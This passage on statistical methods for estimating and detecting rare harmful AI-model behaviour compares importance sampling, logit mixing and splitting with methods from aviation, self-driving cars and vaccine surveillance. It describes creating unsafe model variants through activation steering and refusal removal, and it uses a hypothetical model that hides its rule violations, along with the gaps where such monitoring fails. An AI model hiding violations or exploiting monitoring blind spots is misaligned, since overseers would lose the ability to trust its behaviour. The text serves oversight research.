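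Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by activation extrapolation with recombined states. The simpler version of activation extrapolation, which fits a bell curve, barely beat guessing the same best-fitting constant every time. Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding a prompt that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A model with a backdoor would pose a similar search problem.

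*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to full replies from five safety-trained models with open weights. The prompts were 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and a separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few sampled replies per request, but less safe after 1,000.

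The researchers created the unsafe variant with activation steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. Steering every token strongly would make the replies too unlike the original model's, so they also blended the steered and original models' probabilities or returned to the original model after the first part of a reply. They chose the best settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

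The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading questions. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two.

At a rate of one in 10,000, the ground truth from 10,000 direct samples is based on about one case. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and 10,000 samples are too few to check them.

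The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 0.9 per million with one wording and 19% with another. If one user in 1,000 chose the second wording and the rest chose the first, the overall rate would be about 190 per million. An estimate from one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in traffic. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases did predict the highest probability among the rest well. This approach combines importance sampling with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, and removes the need to track the probability of one fixed sentence.

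### Mixing in a less safe model

The less safe variant can also supply a trend. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Logit mixing takes a weighted average of the original model's scores and the variant's:

mixed logit = *α* × original logit + (1 − *α*) × variant's logit

The analyst samples from mixtures where the behavior is common enough to count, then extrapolates the trend to *α* = 1, the original model. If the behavior occurs in 10% of responses at *α* = 0.4, 1% at 0.6, and 0.1% at 0.8, then each step of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, and the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

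For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, logit mixing needs up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling. The variant is the same model with its tendency to refuse removed. The task uses harmful requests that the model refuses 100 times out of 100, and separates those it obeys at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never obeys in that many. A language model judges the replies, and 100,000 direct samples per request provide the ground truth. Logit mixing also outperforms importance sampling on this task.

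Sorting requests is easier than measuring a rate to within a factor of two, so the saving may be smaller for detecting a shift. The straight line was observed in experiments and may not hold for other models or behaviors. If the variant in the earlier example fails mostly in form B, the line describes form B, and the forecast can miss a more common form A.

### Splitting partial responses

Another group of methods comes from physics and chemistry, where researchers simulate rare events such as a molecule folding into an unusual shape. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt one that copies promising partial responses and drops some of the others. Every token still comes from the original model, so no unsafe variant is needed. The steps are as follows:

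1. Start many responses to the same prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. After a few tokens, sort the partial responses into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the behavior.
3. Give each group about the same number of responses, by copying some and dropping others, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
4. Continue writing, and repeat the sorting and copying at later points.
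5. Add up the weights of the finished responses that show the behavior.

Suppose 100 responses start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look hostile at the first check. The method divides their total weight of 0.02 among 50 copies, giving each a weight of 0.0004. At the next check, five of the 50 look very hostile, with a combined weight of 0.002. The method now splits the 100 responses among three groups, so about 34 go to the very hostile group, each with a weight of about 0.00006. If half of those 34 end in the behavior and no others do, the estimated rate is 0.001. At that rate, a direct sample of 100 responses would contain no cases about 90% of the time.

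Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the responses are grouped. Bad grouping makes it less precise, and the loss of precision can be large. In their example of very rare behavior, TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, continued a prompt with text that a classifier scored as toxic. More than a million direct samples produced only 13 such cases, a rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples.

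The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the story and the toxicity score later, did as well as direct sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Using the toxicity score throughout did only as well as direct sampling with 0.4 times as many. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could not have detected a doubling. By the same measure, Angell and colleagues' method would have needed about 1.6 times as many responses as direct sampling here. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore depends heavily on the model and behavior.

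Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful replies to requests in several categories. Each estimate used 1,024 samples, and the rate in 10,000 direct samples served as the ground truth. For a request about illegal goods, the true rate was about 0.25%. Their estimates averaged 0.31%, compared with 0.57% for Angell and colleagues' method. These rates are thousands of times higher than one per million.

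Splitting also suits long-term monitoring, because the definition of a behavior may change. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, the existing splitting samples still gave estimates close to the new rate. Samples from the steering method, which targeted the old definition, gave an estimate 58% too low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method from physics, transition path sampling, to the even smaller TinyStories-8M. The method starts with a complete story, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors extreme stories, and repeats this many times. Because the strength of this bias is known, the researchers can combine runs with different strengths and recover the original frequencies.

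One experiment compared direct sampling with path sampling on two measures of stories: how hard they were to read and the probability the model assigned to them. Each method could generate about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced few or no stories in the most extreme ranges, while path sampling estimated frequencies orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower intervals. No direct counts exist to check the lowest estimates. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

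Many of the extreme stories that were hardest to read were long repetitions of one syllable, to which the model still assigned high probability. A frequency alone could not have revealed this pattern. An operator could easily watch for such repetition in a log.

### Scoring estimates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion

Deciding which method is best requires a measure of error that works for tiny probabilities. With squared error, an estimate of zero looks almost perfect when the true value is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate:

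*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true rate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, however rare the behavior is. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which an operator would not have.

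Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more flexible loss that stays finite:

∫ (*t* − *p*) × (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*

The small number *ε* prevents an infinite loss at zero. The exponent *α*, unrelated to the mixing weight above, sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When *α* is 2 and *ε* is zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. When *α* is 1.5, the loss penalizes estimates ten times too high and ten times too low about equally. A further weight keeps the most common events from dominating the average.

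Parulekar and Liu also introduce a splitting method that searches among a model's internal activations instead of its texts. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models, with ground truth from the same 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. When the error measure penalized over- and underestimates equally, the method had lower error than the others on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation had the lowest error, because its estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

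An error by the same factor in both estimates does not affect the detection of a shift, because it cancels out of the rate ratio. But activation extrapolation overestimated the rarest events most. If its estimates were 20 times too high at one per billion and twice too high at 100 per billion, a hundredfold rise would look like a tenfold one. If both estimates are zero, the ratio is undefined. These benchmarks score each probability separately, so their rankings do not show which method would be best at comparing two versions.

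### What a 30-fold saving would mean

If the 30-fold reduction applied to comparing two versions at a rate of one case per million, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 783,000 responses from each version instead of 23.5 million. At a million responses a day, judging each version would take about 19 hours instead of 24 days.

| Rate ratio | Direct sampling, responses per version | With a 10-fold saving | With a 30-fold saving |
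|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.65 billion | 165 million | 55 million |
| 1.5 | 78 million | 7.8 million | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 23.5 million | 2.4 million | 783,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 110,000 | 36,000 |

Small changes would still take many samples to detect, but an operator could test for a doubling of the rate before releasing a new version.

Importance sampling might also reduce the number of responses needed by a larger factor as behaviors become rarer. Direct sampling needs ten times as many responses when a behavior is ten times rarer, while the number needed for importance sampling depends mainly on how closely the variant's failures match the original model's. If the match stayed equally close, a 20-fold reduction at one in 10,000 would become a 2,000-fold reduction at one in a million. The experiments with full replies have not tested this, and the collapse to zero on Wu and Hilton's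 rarest tokens is a reason for caution.

### Failures that the sampler cannot find

These methods require a way to score the behavior. Splitting and path sampling work best with a score that rises gradually as a response approaches the behavior, as a toxicity score can. A decision to hide a mistake may be too abrupt to produce a gradual rise. Importance sampling can use a yes-or-no label, but it also needs a variant of the model that often shows the same behavior. A variant that no longer refuses harmful requests, for example, may be no more likely than the original model to hide its mistakes.

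Importance sampling also becomes less precise as responses get longer, because each response's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's contribution to the weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the variance of the weights is 1.7 times the square of their mean. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 22,000 times, so the sample would have to be roughly 13,000 times as large for the same precision. Angell and colleagues stop this growth by returning to the original model early, since later tokens then have a weight of 1. Their experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering, and an agent's transcript is much longer.

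The prompts must also represent real use. If one prompt in 100,000 causes most of the cases, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, no matter how precisely the analyst estimates the probabilities for the other prompts. Drawing the prompts from recent conversations, as replay does, helps only with situations that appear in the logs.

A changed model may also fail in a way that the variant used for sampling rarely produces. In the earlier example, suppose an update raises type A failures from 0.8 to 1.8 per million, which doubles the total rate from one to two per million. If the variant produces type A failures only once per 10,000 responses, most samples of 1,000 will contain none, so the analyst would estimate 0.2 per million for both versions and see no shift. Building a new variant from the updated model may help, but only if it produces type A failures more often.

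An analyst can guard against this by drawing part of the sample directly from the updated model. If a tenth of the 783,000 responses come from it and none shows the behavior, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 38 per million on the rate, whatever form the failure takes. Lowering that limit to one per million still requires 3 million direct responses, because the 30-fold reduction in sample size applies only to failures that the sampler was built to find.

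## How other fields test for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers, makers of self-driving cars and drug regulators have all faced the same shortage of cases, and no statistical method has removed it. They have mostly responded by adding other kinds of evidence or counting something more common than the failure itself.

### Safety-critical software

Critical systems on civil aircraft should fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The standard is therefore not excessive, but testing cannot confirm that a system meets it.

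In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once per 10 billion hours on average, so a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

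Extrapolating from bugs already fixed, which engineers hoped would save time, can still require impractically long testing. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as six bugs were removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and found that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 removals. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last.

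A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the earlier test record does not cover such a fault, so confidence has to come from a long run without failures after the fix. A model update raises the same difficulty.

The aviation industry's certification guidance for software set no target for the probability of errors, because no available method could estimate it reliably, and relied on good development practice instead. Under the British nuclear industry's guidelines, nobody could claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once per 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that figure.

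Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so adding a second version helps much less than it would if failures were independent. Two mechanisms that each fail once per 10,000 demands would, if independent, fail together once per 100 million demands, but Littlewood and Strigini report that this figure is too optimistic for software.

### What a clean record predicts

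Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Suppose the analyst considers every failure probability *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives

∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1), with *p* from 0 to 1

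The average chance of *n* + *m* clean runs is likewise 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more clean runs after *n* have already occurred:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* interactions without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next *m* is barely above one half when *m* equals *n*. After 3 million clean interactions, for example, the next 3 million have about an even chance of containing at least one case. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for hours of operation. Someone with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours to have an even chance of another billion without failure.

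This is consistent with the rule of three. The same prior and 3 million interactions give a 95% probability that the rate is below one per million. But even a rate of one per 4 million would produce at least one case in the next 3 million interactions more than half the time.

### How earlier evidence reduces the data needed

An analyst who knows something about the system can use a gamma prior instead. If λ is the number of cases per million interactions, the prior is proportional to

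λ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ)

A gamma prior with shape *a* and rate *b* can describe an analyst's beliefs about λ, the number of failures per million interactions. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* million interactions is e^(−*n*λ). Multiplying the prior by this chance leaves *a* unchanged and turns *b* into *b* + *n*, so *b* acts like millions of clean interactions that the analyst has already seen. When *a* is 1, the probability that the failure rate is below one per million is 1 − e^(−(*b* + *n*)), which reaches 95% when *b* + *n* is about 3.

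The earlier interactions might come from the previous version of a model. The table shows what happens when the analyst counts different amounts of that record as evidence about the new version.

| Earlier clean interactions counted | New clean interactions needed for 95% | Probability that the rate is below one per million after 1 million new clean interactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 63% |
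| 1 million | 2 million | 86% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 95% |

The last column uses the same new data in every row. Whether the analyst can claim 95% confidence depends entirely on how much they can infer about the new version from the old one, and they can't determine that from the new log.

Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme example in which testing adds almost nothing. An assessor wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Under one gamma prior that leads to this conclusion, the assessor must already put the chance at 46% before testing. Other suitable priors start even closer to 50%.

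A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* products from the same development process have all met a standard, then under a uniform prior, the next one has an (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successful releases, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing, even assuming that the releases are alike.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

The choice of prior can greatly change the prediction. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a million clean runs imply a 50% chance that the next million will also be clean. If the prior instead includes a 1% chance that failure is impossible and is otherwise uniform, that figure rises to 99.995%. The 1% has such a large effect because the uniform prior gives so little weight to very low failure rates.

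In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of a complete prior. The method then finds the least favorable answer among all the priors that fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

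In an invented example, the analyst is 90% sure that a behavior's rate is at most 0.1 per million and has no other view. To test the claim that it is below one per million, the method puts the 90% at exactly 0.1 and the remaining 10% at one per million, where clean data are least able to rule it out. After *n* million clean interactions, the odds in favor of the claim are

(0.9 × e^(−0.1*n*)) / (0.1 × e^(−*n*))

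These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830,000 clean interactions. If the analyst were only 50% sure at the start, it would take 3.3 million, slightly more than the rule of three requires. The smaller sample therefore depends on the analyst's initial 90% confidence, which someone has to justify.

The same approach can allow for doubts about whether tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) apply it to a nuclear plant's safety system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Clustered cases in a deployment log have the same effect.

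### Self-driving cars

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Aim | Miles needed | Time |
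|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |
| Show a 5% improvement, with 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them, and recommended simulations, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence accumulates. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as agreeing with this conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence.

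Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the first distance listed in the table. Its safety page compares Waymo's crashes with those expected from human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
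|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. An independent study by an insurance industry institute found a smaller but still substantial difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an account of that study, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

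Deaths are still too rare to compare, and Waymo does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, Waymo's present total of 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. The mileage needed to show an improvement depends heavily on its size. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles, roughly twice the present total, would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower, assuming deaths are independent.

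Some types of crash are also too rare to compare. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, and the difference is not significant. The record also contains little evidence about freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or about snow, which is uncommon in the cities where Waymo operates.

Waymo's own driving data lacked fatal crashes, so its researchers used a form of replay. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what the company's software would have done. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

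Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would reduce statistical power, so none of this shows whether the latest software is safer than the version before it. At three serious crashes per 271 million miles, detecting a doubling of the rate between two releases would take about 2.1 billion miles with each. For crashes with any injury, it would take about 35 million miles with each.

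### Vaccines and drugs

A new vaccine reaches millions of people after trials too small to reveal very rare side effects. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US program that monitors health records, tests repeatedly for these effects. According to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026), the program developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT.

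The analyst first calculates how many cases, μ, would have occurred by now at the normal rate. If the observed number, *x*, is higher, the test statistic for Poisson counts is

*x* × ln(*x* / μ) − (*x* − μ)

Otherwise, it is zero. This is the log-likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rate ratio, *x*/μ, so the analyst does not have to choose a ratio in advance, which CUSUM requires. Monitoring starts on a known date, when people begin to receive the vaccine. Before then, the analyst sets a critical value that keeps the overall false alarm probability at, say, 5%, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. The value depends on the number of tests planned and the number of cases expected.

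If monitoring ends when the expected number of cases reaches ten, the critical value is about 3.47. In this invented example, one case is expected each week.

| Week | Cases expected so far | Cases observed so far | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 4.42, signal |

Twelve cases would also have been enough in week 5. A single test planned for that week would have needed ten, so being able to check every week requires two more cases.

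*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a trial of the method on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method found the known side effects of four out of five drugs. It raised no alarm for two antihistamines included as negative controls, which are drugs that should not cause the side effect. An AI operator could also monitor behaviors that an update should not affect. If those rise too, the likely cause is a change in the logging or the judge.

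The main difficulty has been the baseline, as it is with deployment logs. When the Datalink's researchers tried sequential testing on whooping cough vaccines, the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from earlier trials. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* traces this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which most likely arose because clinics had become better at collecting data.

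Past records can also change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out that most sequential tests assume that the data behind earlier tests stay fixed. An operator who runs a new judge on old logs breaks this assumption.

Drug regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, which tested for 15 health problems each month, describes its comparison with historical rates as a rapid screen that controls poorly for other causes. But of the 18 such studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025), two thirds reported only the search for signals and no rigorous follow-up.

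### Counting more frequent precursors

A precursor is a more common event that sometimes leads to the rare one, as a minor crash might have been a fatal one. If a share *c* of precursors leads to the outcome, then

outcome rate = precursor rate × *c*

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of every million interactions and hides the violation in 1% of those cases, or once per million interactions. Detecting a doubling in the rate of rule-breaking takes about 235,000 interactions per period, a hundredth of the number needed to detect a doubling in hidden violations directly.

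This works only if *c* stays the same. If the model starts hiding 2% of its violations, the outcome doubles while the precursor count does not change. If the model breaks the rule half as often but hides four times the share, the outcome also doubles while the precursor count falls, and an operator who watches only the precursor will report an improvement. Confirming that *c* has not doubled requires enough cases of the rare outcome itself, so it is no faster than measuring the outcome directly.

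The driving data show that the link between injury crashes and serious ones can change. Among human drivers, about 5.7% of expected injury crashes (58 out of 1,024) involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. If the rates were the same, chance would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap could come from differences in how the crashes were recorded, since Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category if it cannot obtain the police report. However, the human injury figure was adjusted upward for unreported crashes, and removing that adjustment would widen the gap.

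A different mix of crashes is a plausible reason. *Rise of the machines*, the abstract of the insurance institute's study, reports that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. On Waymo's page, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles in which Waymo's largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles.

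In this case the precursor understated the improvement, because serious crashes fell even more than injury crashes. But a different driver could have had fewer minor crashes and the same number of deadly ones. The relationship between minor and serious crashes is more likely to hold between two releases of the same software than between software and human drivers, but Waymo has had too few serious crashes to check this.

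In software engineering, Butler and Finelli's trend predicts the rates of rare bugs from those of common ones, but nobody could run the program for long enough to check the prediction. Common failures are better candidates for precursors of rare ones when they share a cause. For instance, a model has to break a rule before it can hide having done so, whereas its spelling mistakes have no obvious connection with either.

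### Where AI differs

A vaccine's formula usually stays the same, and human drivers change slowly and separately, but an AI developer can replace the model behind every conversation in a day. In terms of the gamma prior, an update can reset *b* to zero without anyone knowing. Copies of a model also share their faults, so a million clean conversations in one kind of situation can be followed by a million bad ones in another. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly kept their downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

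AI developers can collect data on a new model much faster than Waymo can collect data on new driving software. In June 2025, ChatGPT's consumer users sent as many messages every two and a half hours as Waymo's cars have driven miles in their entire history. If a developer gave a new model 1% of that traffic, it could collect the 23.5 million messages needed to detect a doubling from one per million in less than a day. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, but it might need weeks to detect a doubling in its rate of injury crashes.

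Judging the messages is harder than collecting them. The insurance institute's researchers read reports of 736 crashes and classified 22% as serious enough to report to the police. They consider this method unsustainable as the fleets grow. They also started with a list of crashes, because a car that hits something usually leaves damage and a company has to report it, whereas no such list exists for hidden mistakes in a deployment log.
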